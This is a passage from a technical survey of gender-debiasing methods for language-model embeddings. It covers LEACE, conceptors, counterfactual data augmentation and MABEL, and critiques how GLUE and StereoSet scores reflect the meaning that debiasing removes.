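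Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, and when the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings is invertible, the general formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here, μ is the mean of all embeddings, δ is the feminine mean minus the masculine mean, and w is the direction that best predicts gender after accounting for correlations between dimensions. LEACE uses w to calculate how much to subtract and subtracts it along δ, whereas ordinary projection uses the same direction for both steps.

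In the small example, w points along the first coordinate, which is 1 for every feminine word and −1 for every masculine word. LEACE therefore subtracts (1, 1) from every feminine embedding and (−1, −1) from every masculine one. Each group then has embeddings at both (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average squared change is 2, compared with 2.5 for projecting along the mean difference and 3 for two rounds of INLP.

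The formula transforms the embeddings of one layer. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing to cover the whole network. This method fits and applies a separate transformation at each layer in turn, so each one acts on embeddings already changed by the earlier ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues' layer-by-layer projection has the same structure.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that two feminine words lie at −1 and 1 on some axis and two masculine words lie at 0. The means are equal, so logistic regression learns nothing, but distance from zero identifies every word's gender. A linear classifier with a threshold at 0.5 also classifies three of the four words correctly, because the guarantee concerns convex losses, not accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender remained recoverable in this way after INLP, when a small neural network still predicted it from the GloVe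 embeddings with 85.0% accuracy.

Nonlinear erasure is possible but harder. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) prevented several families of nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 97% accuracy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to near chance in some settings, but the protection was stronger when the method kept fewer dimensions. For many uses, protection against linear classifiers may be enough. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class linear classifier trained on the erased embeddings cannot reveal the erased concept.

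The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the transformation, taken as a whole. Gender may be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the task and the protected attribute are correlated, as profession and gender are, no transformation can make the attribute linearly unpredictable both overall and within each task label while keeping a linear signal for the task. They studied image embeddings, and in all four models they tested on photographs of faces, attributes remained detectable within a task label after LEACE.

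Whether the theorem covers profession words also depends on which embeddings are labelled. If only the embeddings of "she", "he" and other attribute words are labelled, it does not cover "nurse". Covering "nurse" would require labelling professions by their stereotype, much as Ravfogel and colleagues did with the GloVe vocabulary.

### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that shrinks directions by different amounts instead of deleting some and keeping others. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, Li, Ungar and Sedoc collect n embeddings of gendered words, x₁ to xₙ, and look for the matrix C that minimises

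(1/n) × the sum of ‖xᵢ − Cxᵢ‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term rewards C for reproducing the gendered embeddings, and the second keeps it small. The solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and R is the correlation matrix of the embeddings, meaning the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. To debias an embedding, they multiply it by I − C, the conceptor's logical NOT.

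Along a direction in which the gendered embeddings have a mean square of σ, C keeps a share σ/(σ + α⁻²) and I − C keeps the rest. With the default α = 1, debiasing removes 90% of a component with σ = 9, half of one with σ = 1 and 9% of one with σ = 0.1. The softness of the projection therefore depends on the scale of the embeddings. The published pseudocode leaves out the division by n, which would bring the result much closer to a hard projection for long word lists.

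Like context debiasing, the method uses the gendered embeddings themselves rather than their differences, so it also removes what "he" and "she" share. For the earlier vectors he = (1, 2, 0) and she = (−1, 2, 0), R has the diagonal entries 1, 4 and 0, so I − C keeps 50% of the gender coordinate but only 20% of the shared one. "Nurse" changes from (−0.5, 1.5, 1) to (−0.25, 0.3, 1). If the pronouns are transformed too, the difference between the cosines of "nurse" with "she" and with "he" rises from 0.24 to 0.36. This invented example shows that a conceptor can halve a word's gender component without bringing the word closer to neutral.

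Li and colleagues tested two uses of conceptors. Post-processing multiplies a layer's output by I − C and leaves the model unchanged. Conceptor-intervened BERT, or CI-BERT, places such a matrix after every layer, so each layer receives debiased input, and then continues training the whole model. The table shows their results for BERT-base, with the average effect size on six SEAT gender tests. For comparison, they quote an earlier survey's results for INLP and for SentenceDebias, which projects one gender direction out of the final sentence vector.

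| Version of BERT | SEAT average | GLUE average | WinoBias stereotype | WinoBias skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 77.7 | 11.2 | 38.3 |
| Conceptor post-processing | 0.31 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| CI-BERT | 0.28 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 17.0 |
| INLP | 0.20 | 76.8 | | |
| SentenceDebias | 0.43 | 77.8 | | |

Post-processing halved the SEAT average to 0.31 without lowering GLUE scores. But the researchers chose the corpus and word lists that gave the best SEAT results, so 0.31 is probably somewhat too low. Other settings with the same corpus gave about 0.35 to 0.40. With default settings, the average for BERT-large fell from 0.33 to 0.21.

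The WinoBias results are less favourable. In this test, a model decides which occupation a pronoun refers to. The stereotype score is the gap in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it, and skew is the gap between masculine and feminine pronouns. Post-processing reduced skew but more than doubled the stereotype score. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because the two scores tend to trade off, but the stereotype score is more relevant to removing stereotypes from profession words.

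CI-BERT improved both scores, and its average performance on the test also rose. Li and colleagues then separated the effect of the matrices from that of the training. Adding the matrices to the original weights reduced the SEAT average to 0.34. Putting the newly trained weights into an ordinary BERT, without the matrices, gave 0.59, almost the original value. Most of the reduction came from the matrices, and training did little to reduce bias in the weights themselves. The SEAT average fluctuated and rose again as training continued, perhaps because the model was relearning the bias.

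### Comparison with context debiasing

| Method | Main cost | To undo it | Layers changed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | task fine-tuning | restore the token table | input, then all later layers indirectly | no component along one direction at the input |
| INLP | up to hundreds of classifiers | drop the matrix | the layer it is fitted to | the linear classifiers it trained no longer work |
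| LEACE | one formula, labelled embeddings | drop the matrix | one, or all with scrubbing | no linear classifier beats a constant guess on the fitting data |
| Conceptor post-processing | one matrix inversion per layer | drop the matrix | the layer it is fitted to | none |
| CI-BERT | continued training | reload the original model | all | none |
| Context debiasing | fine-tuning | reload the original model | all | none |

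A separate projection matrix lets users switch debiasing on for one task and off for another with a single copy of the model, but it also lets anyone with access to the model remove the debiasing. Saving compute is a weaker argument for projection than it seems, because Kaneko and Bollegala needed only one gaming graphics card for context debiasing. Being able to undo the debiasing isn't a decisive advantage either, since anyone can download the original BERT again.

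The methods differ more in how they affect other layers. Applying a projection matrix after the last layer leaves gender information in all the layers below, where later fine-tuning can use it. A projection at the input affects every layer, but the layers can rebuild gender from whatever the removed direction did not capture. Context debiasing acts on every layer but does not ensure that any of them becomes neutral.

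The projection methods do at least as well as context debiasing on SEAT. INLP reduced the SEAT-6 effect from 0.93 to 0.32 and conceptors reduced it to 0.39, while context debiasing reduced it from 1.04 to 0.68. On SEAT-8, INLP reduced the effect from 0.78 to 0.19, while conceptors and context debiasing both ended near 0.60. Because the figures come from different implementations and SEAT is noisy, only INLP's lead on SEAT-8 is large enough to take seriously.

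## Can training remove stereotypes and keep the gender a sentence states?

In "The nurse said he was tired", the nurse is a man, and a debiased model should still represent him as one. But the two loss terms in context debiasing conflict in sentences like this, because the alignment penalty reduces the gender component of "nurse" while the semantic regulariser preserves it.

An invented example shows what a better method would have to do. Suppose positive numbers are feminine and the stereotype adds 0.5 to the gender component of "nurse", while "she" adds 1 and "he" subtracts 1.

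| Sentence | Original | Hard projection | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse was tired | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse said she was tired | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The nurse said he was tired | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Projection sets all three components to zero, so the model can no longer get the gender from "nurse", though it could still get it from "he". The ideal method instead subtracts 0.5 from each component, which removes the stereotype and keeps the gender the sentence states. Real models are harder to correct because the stereotyped and stated parts may not simply add together.

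Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, built a test that covers both parts. It has 984 sentences whose context implies the gender of a hidden word and 1,522 whose context doesn't. For each sentence, they take the gap between the model's highest probability for a feminine word and its highest for a masculine one. The gap should be large in the first group and small in the second. If S is the average gap in the first group and N is one minus the average gap in the second, the combined score is

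2SN / (S + N)

A model that always gives both genders the same probability has N = 1 but S = 0, so it scores zero. The best unmodified model, XLNet-large, scored 70%, and a human annotator scored 94%. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that debiasing methods usually make models more neutral but also remove useful gender knowledge. Their score can understate this loss because it ignores the sign of the gap, so a model that confidently picks the wrong gender gets full credit.

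### Separating gender from occupation

One way to keep factual gender is the approach *OSCaR* proposes, which makes the gender and occupation directions orthogonal without deleting either. The method changes vectors only within the plane that contains both directions. It keeps one direction fixed, rotates the other until the two are at right angles, and rotates every other vector by an amount that depends on its position in the plane.

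If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the second turns by 30 degrees. A word 30 degrees from the fixed direction, halfway to the second, turns by 15 degrees, and a word along the fixed direction doesn't move. No two vectors end up in the same place, so the operation loses no information, but hard projection merges all vectors that differ only in their gender component.

The experiments use the difference between "he" and "she" as the gender direction and the first principal component of a list of occupation words as the occupation direction. They measure bias with the neutral pairs from Dev and colleagues' inference test. Two new sets of sentence pairs test whether the model keeps the gender a sentence states. For example, "The lady bought a bagel" should entail "The woman bought a bagel" and contradict "The man bought a bagel". The table gives the percentage of correct answers after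 training on SNLI.

| Model | Treatment | Neutral pairs | Entailment pairs | Contradiction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| | projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| | OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | none | 32.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| | projection | 41.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| | OSCaR | 58.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 |

Projection damages factual gender in GloVe's static embeddings, and OSCaR damages it less. In RoBERTa, projection did no damage, so OSCaR's advantage was that it removed more bias. This may be partly because both treatments changed only RoBERTa's starting vectors, and fine-tuning then updated the whole model. The test also covers only words that are gendered by definition, such as "lady", and doesn't check whether a model connects "nurse" with "he".

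In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) train probes to find which components of an embedding carry the stereotype and which carry factual gender, then filter out the stereotype components. They report less bias in profession words without a significant loss in language modelling. Limisiewicz and colleagues later developed the idea into a two-dimensional erasure method.

The more the stereotype and factual gender signals overlap, the more factual gender this filter removes along with the stereotype. If the stereotype lies along (1, 0) and factual gender is (0.6, 0.8), removing the stereotype direction leaves (0, 0.8), so factual gender keeps 80% of its original length. If both lie along (1, 0), no factual gender is left.

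Generative models appear to use many of the same components for stereotyped gender and stated gender. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's performance on a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for completing sentences like "The nurse identifies as ___" also reproduced the model's full performance on sentences like "She identifies as ___".

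They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped answers. The average probability of a stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, and that of a factually correct answer fell from 91.5% to 79.9%. The first drop was nearly twice as large, so the stereotypical and factual gender signals are not identical. Switching off whole neurons is cruder than filtering directions, so a more selective method might do better.

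### Swapping gender in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data without directly constraining the embeddings. For example, it adds "The nurse said she had lost her keys" to a corpus that contains "The nurse said he had lost his keys", and the model continues its masked-word training on both sentences. "Nurse" now occurs equally often with "he" and "she", but "he" still goes with "his" and "she" with "her". The model can therefore lower its error by using the gender stated in the sentence, but not by inferring gender from the profession. This is close to the ideal in the first table.

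In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested the method on BERT and DistilBERT. They selected about 3,200 news sentences that contain "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, added the swapped versions and trained for 200 epochs. They ran separate experiments for "his" and "her" and for first names.

To measure bias, they hid the pronoun in 51 templates such as "___ dreams of being a good nurse". For each occupation, they averaged log₂(P(he)/P(she)) over the templates and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over all occupations. A score of 0 means the pronouns are equally probable, and a score of 1 means one is typically twice as probable as the other.

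| Model | "He" and "she" | "His" and "her" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 → 0.08 | 2.51 → 0.36 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 → 0.15 | 2.55 → 0.47 |

Training lowered BERT-base's typical ratio between "he" and "she" from about 2.4 to 1.06. The test used new templates but the same pronouns and occupations as the training data, so the scores don't show whether the effect extends to other occupations. Hossain and colleagues also didn't test whether the models still follow a pronoun when a sentence contains one. Their only check of quality was SST-2, a film-review sentiment task that requires little knowledge of gender, and BERT-base's accuracy on it stayed at about 92%.

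They did not debias RoBERTa or ALBERT because these models' vocabularies lack some of the occupation words. RoBERTa, for example, splits "engineer" into pieces, which makes the word difficult to predict at a single hidden position. This looks like a limit of their set-up more than of the method. The split doesn't matter when the hidden word is "he" or "she", and they did measure RoBERTa's original pronoun bias, which was 1.64 for the base version. Context debiasing handles split words by averaging the pieces, and other researchers have trained RoBERTa on swapped text.

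Automatic swapping also produces odd sentences. One of Hossain and colleagues' examples changes Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, to "Cynthia Geithner" and "this guy" to "this feminine". *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports that classic swapping often weakens language modelling. To counter this, it uses large language models to write richer context around the swapped text, which brings the text closer to the original training data, and filters out uncertain output.

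Yarrabelly and colleagues raise another objection in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*. Swapping pronouns weakens legitimate associations of words that have no counterpart, such as "beard". They instead block the path between gendered words and other nouns during training:

1. Hide some of the nouns and train BERT to predict them without access to the gendered words.
2. Hide some of the gendered words and train BERT to predict them without access to the other nouns.

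In "The nurse said he was tired", BERT has to predict "nurse" and "he" each without the other as context. When the model predicts a neutral word, an extra loss term adds up |f(x) − f(y)| over gendered pairs (x, y) such as "he" and "she", where f is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities.

This method has the same problem with "beard", because it treats every noun outside the list of gendered words as neutral. It also doesn't train the model to connect a profession with a stated pronoun.

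The researchers applied the CrowS-Pairs scoring to sentences from WinoBias, the test in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. The ideal score is 50. Working out which occupation the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world in type 1 sentences, but only grammar in type 2.

| Version of BERT | Type 1, test set | Type 2, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Blocked attention | 50.8 | 52.3 |
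| Blocked attention and extra loss | 51.5 | 54.0 |

Each percentage is consistent with a set of 396 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the improvement is convincing only for type 2. The extra loss didn't help on either test set. With it, BERT's score on CoLA, the grammar task in GLUE, fell from 57.6 to 54.1, while QNLI stayed at 91.3 and SST-2 rose slightly.

Researchers also trained BERT to predict the gender of hidden words, using swapped gender labels. The resulting model gave "he" and "she" similar probabilities in "___ is a doctor", but both were very low. This result would count as a success under a measure based only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

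### Aligning gender-swapped entailment pairs

MABEL, the method of He and colleagues, also uses swapped text, but in pairs of sentences where the first entails the second. They take pairs with at least one gendered word from SNLI and MNLI and swap the gender in both sentences. Write p and h for the embeddings of the two original sentences and p̂ and ĥ for those of the swapped ones. The alignment loss is the average over all pairs of

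(sim(p̂, ĥ) − sim(p, h))²

where sim is the cosine. If an original pair has a similarity of 0.8 and its swapped version 0.6, the pair contributes 0.04. The loss doesn't require p and p̂ to be the same, so the model can represent a man and a woman differently as long as the inference is equally strong for both.

A second, contrastive loss pulls each first sentence towards the sentence it entails and pushes it away from the others in the batch. These others include the swapped version of the entailed sentence. A sentence about a woman therefore moves away from a conclusion about a man, which should help to preserve factual gender. The third loss is BERT's original masked-word objective. The total is

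L = (1 − α)L_contrastive + αL_alignment + λL_masked

with α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. Training takes less than eight hours on one GPU.

He et al. removed each of the three training losses in turn. Without the masked-word loss, the StereoSet language modelling score fell from 84.6 to 55.8. Removing either of the other two lowered the Net Neutral score on the inference test from 91.7 to between 85 and 88, and raised the CrowS-Pairs score from 50.8 to about 54.

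The choice of training data mattered more for the inference test. With ordinary unlabelled sentences in place of the entailment pairs, Net Neutral was 78.0, slightly below the original BERT's 79.9. Much of MABEL's lead on that test may therefore come from training on inference data. The CrowS-Pairs score was still 52.7 with unlabelled sentences, so the data explain less of the improvement there.

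### Protecting the original model

Whereas context debiasing protects embeddings, and only those in attribute sentences, elastic weight consolidation protects the model's parameters. It adds the penalty

(λ/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² over all parameters i

Here, θᵢ* is the original value of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on that parameter. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of those predictions. With λ = 1, changing a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if Fᵢ is 10 but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training can therefore change the parameters that matter least to the original model with little penalty.

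The penalty can protect words in any kind of sentence if the text used to estimate Fᵢ is varied enough. But it does not distinguish factual gender from stereotypes. Both help BERT predict hidden words, so the parameters behind either can have a high Fᵢ. Training therefore needs another loss that targets stereotypes. In a method called ASE, Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) combine elastic weight consolidation with a term that neutralises stereotypes while the model learns to work out which words refer to the same person or thing (coreference resolution).

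*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a different regulariser to existing methods. It builds on neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in the training of a classifier. In this pattern, the representations of each class gather around their mean, and this mean lines up with the weights the classifier uses to recognise the class.

A language model treats each word in its vocabulary as a class c. The vector w_c holds the weights for predicting that word, and μ_c is the average final hidden state at positions where it is the correct answer. The regulariser is the standard deviation, over 425 gendered words, of the cosine between w_c and μ_c − μ, where μ is the overall mean. With only "he" and "she", it would be positive if their cosines were 0.5 and 0.3, and zero if both were 0.4.

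The regulariser makes the alignment equally good for all gendered words, but it doesn't include professions, and it would also be zero if the alignment were equally poor for every word. The case for it is therefore empirical. Xu and colleagues found a lower standard deviation in three debiased versions of BERT than in the original. It fell from 0.096 to 0.070 for MABEL, but only from 0.063 to 0.056 for ASE and from 0.062 to 0.056 for a model trained on gender-swapped text.

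Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, learn which parameters to change in the first place. They use sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could" and compute two gradients, one for the factual answer "she" and one for the counterfactual "he". The difference between them cancels whatever the two predictions have in common. A small network then compresses the factual gradient into a single number h between −1 and 1 and tries to reconstruct the difference from it:

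h = tanh(u·∇₊ + b), with h·d + c ≈ ∇₊ − ∇₋

where ∇₊ and ∇₋ are the factual and counterfactual gradients, and u, b, d and c are learned. The sign of h shows the gender. To change the model, they choose a value of h and a step size and add that multiple of h·d + c to the parameters. They try many combinations and keep one that balances feminine and masculine predictions without much damage to language modelling.

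This procedure risks removing factual gender because it trains the model on sentences in which a name determines the pronoun. Drechsel and Herbold describe the debiasing direction as removing established factual associations. If the model stores stereotypes in the same parameters as these associations, weakening either will also weaken the other.

Judged by 95% confidence intervals, no method significantly improved SEAT or CrowS-Pairs in any of the four masked language models. On StereoSet, only the combination of GRADIEND and INLP significantly improved the stereotype score in all four. In BERT-base, the combination scored 55.1 and INLP alone scored 55.0, so adding GRADIEND to INLP did not improve the score. It helped more in RoBERTa, where INLP alone lowered the score from 66.8 to 62.7 and the combination lowered it to 60.5.

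A good StereoSet score is weak evidence that a model keeps the gender a sentence states. One RoBERTa model, deliberately trained to favour feminine pronouns, gave them an average probability of 98% on the data used to select it. Its StereoSet score was still 62.6, slightly better than the 63.9 of the version meant to be balanced.

### Comparisons with context debiasing

He et al. ran context debiasing alongside MABEL. Xu et al. reused those results as a baseline for ASE, BEC and versions with the collapse regulariser. BEC is a BERT that Xu et al. trained on gender-swapped text using a method by Bartl et al. The WinoBias columns give the difference in F1 score, after fine-tuning on coreference, between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The GLUE column averages the seven tasks for which every model has a score.

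| Version of BERT | StereoSet language score | StereoSet stereotype score | WinoBias gap, type 1 | WinoBias gap, type 2 | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2 | 60.3 | 32.8 | 12.5 | 80.5 |
| Context debiasing | 85.4 | 59.4 | 26.1 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| MABEL | 84.8 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 3.4 | 80.7 |
| MABEL with collapse | 83.6 | 55.4 | 16.9 | 2.0 | 80.0 |
| ASE | 83.8 | 57.3 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 78.8 |
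| ASE with collapse | 84.1 | 56.4 | 27.1 | 8.2 | 79.3 |
| BEC | 86.0 | 58.3 | 23.7 | 7.1 | 80.4 |
| BEC with collapse | 86.0 | 57.9 | 21.9 | 6.9 | 80.5 |

MABEL beat context debiasing on everything except the StereoSet language score. It also did better on CrowS-Pairs (50.8 against 58.0) and on Net Neutral in the inference test (90.0 against 85.8). BEC beat context debiasing in every column of the table, though its leads on StereoSet are small. ASE did better than context debiasing on the stereotype score and GLUE but worse on WinoBias, even though Park and colleagues designed it for coreference. Since ASE combines two terms, these results don't isolate the effect of elastic weight consolidation.

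The type 2 sentences in WinoBias come closest to the problem of the male nurse. Grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, so a model that follows the grammar should do equally well whether or not the pronoun fits the stereotype. Context debiasing narrowed the gap by 2.9 points, but about half of this came from worse results on sentences that fit a stereotype, where F1 fell from 94.7 to 93.2. On sentences that contradict one, F1 rose from 82.2 to 83.6. MABEL raised F1 to 96.2 on sentences that fit a stereotype and 92.8 on those that contradict one, which is much stronger evidence that a model has learned to follow the grammar.

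On type 1 sentences, the collapse regulariser narrowed MABEL's F1 gap between stereotypical sentences and those that contradict a stereotype from 23.7 to 16.9. This is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the narrowing came from a drop on stereotypical sentences, from 84.9 to 81.1. For ASE on type 2, both scores rose, and F1 on sentences that contradict a stereotype went from 76.4 to 84.4.

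The other methods lack such a comparison. OSCaR's baselines were projection, hard debiasing and INLP. Yarrabelly and colleagues used SentenceDebias as a baseline, and Hossain and colleagues used only the original models. GRADIEND's baselines included INLP, SentenceDebias and gender-swapped text, but not context debiasing.

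## How much meaning is lost, and do standard benchmarks show it?

Measured drops in BERT-base's average GLUE score after context debiasing range from a fraction of a point to about two and a half points. GLUE can detect severe damage, as RoBERTa's 12-point drop shows. But a small change in the average is weak evidence that a model preserves the meaning of words like "nurse", because few GLUE examples contain them and fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks can repair some of the damage before the test.

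### Few examples contain the words that matter

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, searched GLUE's development sets for the words that context debiasing uses. Of the 59,896 examples, 11% contain an occupation word and 24% contain a female word. The share with an occupation word ranges from 8% in QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, to 34% in RTE.

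Suppose debiasing lowers accuracy by 5 points on examples with an occupation word and has no other effect. In SST-2, the film-review task, 75 of 872 examples have one, so the score would fall by 5 × 75/872 = 0.43 points. The average over all nine tasks would fall by about 0.75 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

Hossain and colleagues checked the quality of their debiased models only on SST-2, and only 75 of the reviews in that test mention an occupation, which weakens the check. They repeated the debiasing with ten random seeds, which reduces the noise from training but doesn't make up for the small number of relevant reviews.

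A task in which every example is about an occupation avoids the problem. He et al. fine-tuned models to predict people's professions from short biographies. The original BERT was right 84.1% of the time and the context-debiased version 83.7%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for men and 0.3 for women. BERT therefore seems to keep most of what it needs to recognise a profession after context debiasing, or at least to be able to relearn it.

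### Splitting GLUE by word

Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each full training set, then separately scored the development examples containing female, male and occupation words. The table shows how much context debiasing changed the scores on six tasks, and how much one example moves each score if the score is plain accuracy.

| Task | All examples | Female words | One example | Occupation words | One example |
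|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −0.05 | −0.47 | 0.03 | −0.32 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | +0.25 | −0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| SST-2 | +0.22 | −0.15 | 0.53 | −0.12 | 1.33 |
| RTE | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.88 | −0.73 | 1.06 |
| MRPC | −0.88 | −1.01 | 0.99 | −0.92 | 1.04 |
| WNLI | −1.52 | −1.88 | 3.70 | −1.61 | 16.67 |

On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, the debiased model scores higher overall but lower on examples with female words. Across all nine tasks, scores fall by an average of 0.3 points on all examples and 0.6 points on those with female words. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that standard evaluations underestimate the impact of debiasing, though even by their figures, the loss that these evaluations miss is small.

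The individual differences in score could also be due to chance. MNLI has 3,467 examples with female words, so a fall of 0.47 points is about 16 answers. Suppose that on 5% of those examples, or 173, only one of the original and debiased models is right. If each model were equally likely to be the right one, the gap between their totals would have a standard error of √173, or about 13 answers. A loss of 16 would then be well within chance. On QNLI, the fall of 0.19 points is four answers out of 2,149.

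In the smaller tasks, most of the reported changes are smaller than the effect of a single answer. MRPC has 96 examples with occupation words, so one answer changes the score by 1.04 points, more than the reported fall of 0.92. WNLI has six, so one answer changes the score by 16.67 points, and a single run could not produce the reported fall of 1.61. Getting that figure by averaging would take at least 31 runs, and the paper mentions no repeated runs.

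The QNLI figures are also hard to reconcile. A rise of 0.25 points on all 5,463 examples means about 14 more correct answers, but a fall of 0.06 points on the 5,371 examples with male words means about three fewer. There would have to be about 17 more correct answers on the remaining 92 examples, a gain of 18 points.

It is hard to believe those counts, which have a word such as "he" or "man" appearing in 98% of QNLI examples and all 71 in WNLI. The search may have matched letters inside other words, such as "he" in "the" or "her" in "other". If so, many of the "female" examples have nothing to do with women.

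The pattern across tasks is better evidence than any single figure. Examples with female words did worse than the full set in all nine tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if the tasks were independent and either direction equally likely. Kaneko and colleagues also varied the strength of counterfactual data augmentation by swapping gender in 0% to 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10%. On the three largest tasks, the losses on examples with female, male and occupation words grew with the share swapped. On the full sets of QQP and MNLI, the losses rose and fell. We would expect this difference if the other examples in the full sets diluted the losses, although this experiment did not include context debiasing.

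But the larger drop on examples with female words may not come from gender. Kaneko and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and uses no word lists. It lowered the average score by 0.3 points on all examples and 0.6 on those with female words, the same as context debiasing. Text length could explain this, because longer texts are more likely to contain any given word and may be harder for a model that has been disrupted in any way. Scoring examples that contain equally common words unrelated to gender would show whether gender or length causes the larger drop.

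### Measuring language modelling before fine-tuning

Dilution is not the only reason GLUE can miss damage. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared GLUE with two tests that involve no fine-tuning. One is StereoSet's language modelling score. The other is pseudo-perplexity, for which they hid each word of a text in turn:

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(wᵢ | all the other words))

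N is the number of words, and a lower score is better. A model that gave every hidden word a probability of 1/4 would score 4. The text was a tenth of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Version of BERT | Pseudo-perplexity | StereoSet language score | GLUE | GLUE without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.47 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 82.0 |
| Gender-swapped text | 4.10 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
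| Dropout | 4.20 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| INLP | 6.15 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 82.2 |
| SentenceDebias | 4.48 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Self-Debias | 5.49 | 84.1 | | |

Self-Debias lowers the probability of words that the model favours when prompted to discriminate. It changes only the predictions, so GLUE can't test it.

INLP raised pseudo-perplexity by 38%, yet its GLUE average without WNLI rose slightly. The contrast is starker for ALBERT trained on gender-swapped text, whose StereoSet language score fell from 89.8 to 77.1 while its GLUE average fell only from 79.1 to 78.1. Meade and colleagues conclude that debiasing tends to worsen language modelling but has little effect on understanding tasks, probably because fine-tuning lets a model relearn what the task requires. They did not test context debiasing.

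There are exceptions in both directions. Gender-swapped text and dropout improved BERT's pseudo-perplexity, which Meade and colleagues attribute to the extra training on Wikipedia that both methods involve. The improvement may therefore reflect the choice of test text more than the quality of the model. The StereoSet score fell slightly with both methods. Dropout also lowered ALBERT's score on CoLA, the grammar task, from 55.5 to 12.4, while its MNLI score barely changed.

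Drechsel and Herbold found much the same across seven models, including two versions of Llama. They also tested the models on SuperGLUE, a second collection of language-understanding tasks. With LEACE, the average GLUE score was unchanged and the SuperGLUE score fell by 1.7 points. With R-LACE, a related erasure method, GLUE fell by 0.1 points and SuperGLUE by 1.9. SuperGLUE may be more sensitive to this kind of damage, though gender-swapped text raised the SuperGLUE score by 1.4 points on five of the models.

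Language modelling scores can instead exaggerate how much meaning is lost. A masked language model predicts words with a final layer that was trained on embeddings in their original positions. If debiasing applied the same rotation to every embedding, no information would be lost, but the old prediction layer would fail. He et al. give a similar explanation for why MABEL's language modelling score collapsed when they trained it without the masked-word loss.

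The same problem may have exaggerated the worst result for context debiasing, a 26-point fall in BERT-large's overall StereoSet language score. Yang and colleagues attached the original prediction layer to the debiased model. The overall score comes from 5,770 items, so the fall is not sampling noise, but it may reflect both lost meaning and a mismatch between the changed embeddings and the original prediction layer. The gender score hardly changed, but it comes from only 149 items and has a standard error of about three points.

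In either case, the damage was greatest outside the topic of gender, so scoring only examples with gendered words, as Kaneko and colleagues recommend, could miss it. Examples that mention a profession but contain no gendered word would reveal more of the damage.

### Eleven answers in WNLI

INLP's GLUE average in the survey fell by a full point because of WNLI alone, where its score dropped from 43.7 to 32.9. Recent papers still include WNLI in their averages. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models to make similar predictions whichever social group a prompt mentions. They report that BERT's GLUE average went from 79.2 to 79.1, as evidence that the model kept its abilities.

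A rival method, Auto-Debias, looks more harmful in their comparison, with an average of 77.4, but nearly all of its gap from the original BERT comes from 11 answers on one task, WNLI. Auto-Debias answered 29 of the task's 71 examples correctly, and the original BERT answered 40. Without WNLI, the averages are 82.1 for the original, 82.0 for Auto-Debias and 81.9 for the new method. For ALBERT, Lan and colleagues report a gain from 78.4 to 79.7, which becomes a loss of 0.3 points without WNLI.

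### Measuring distortion in static embeddings

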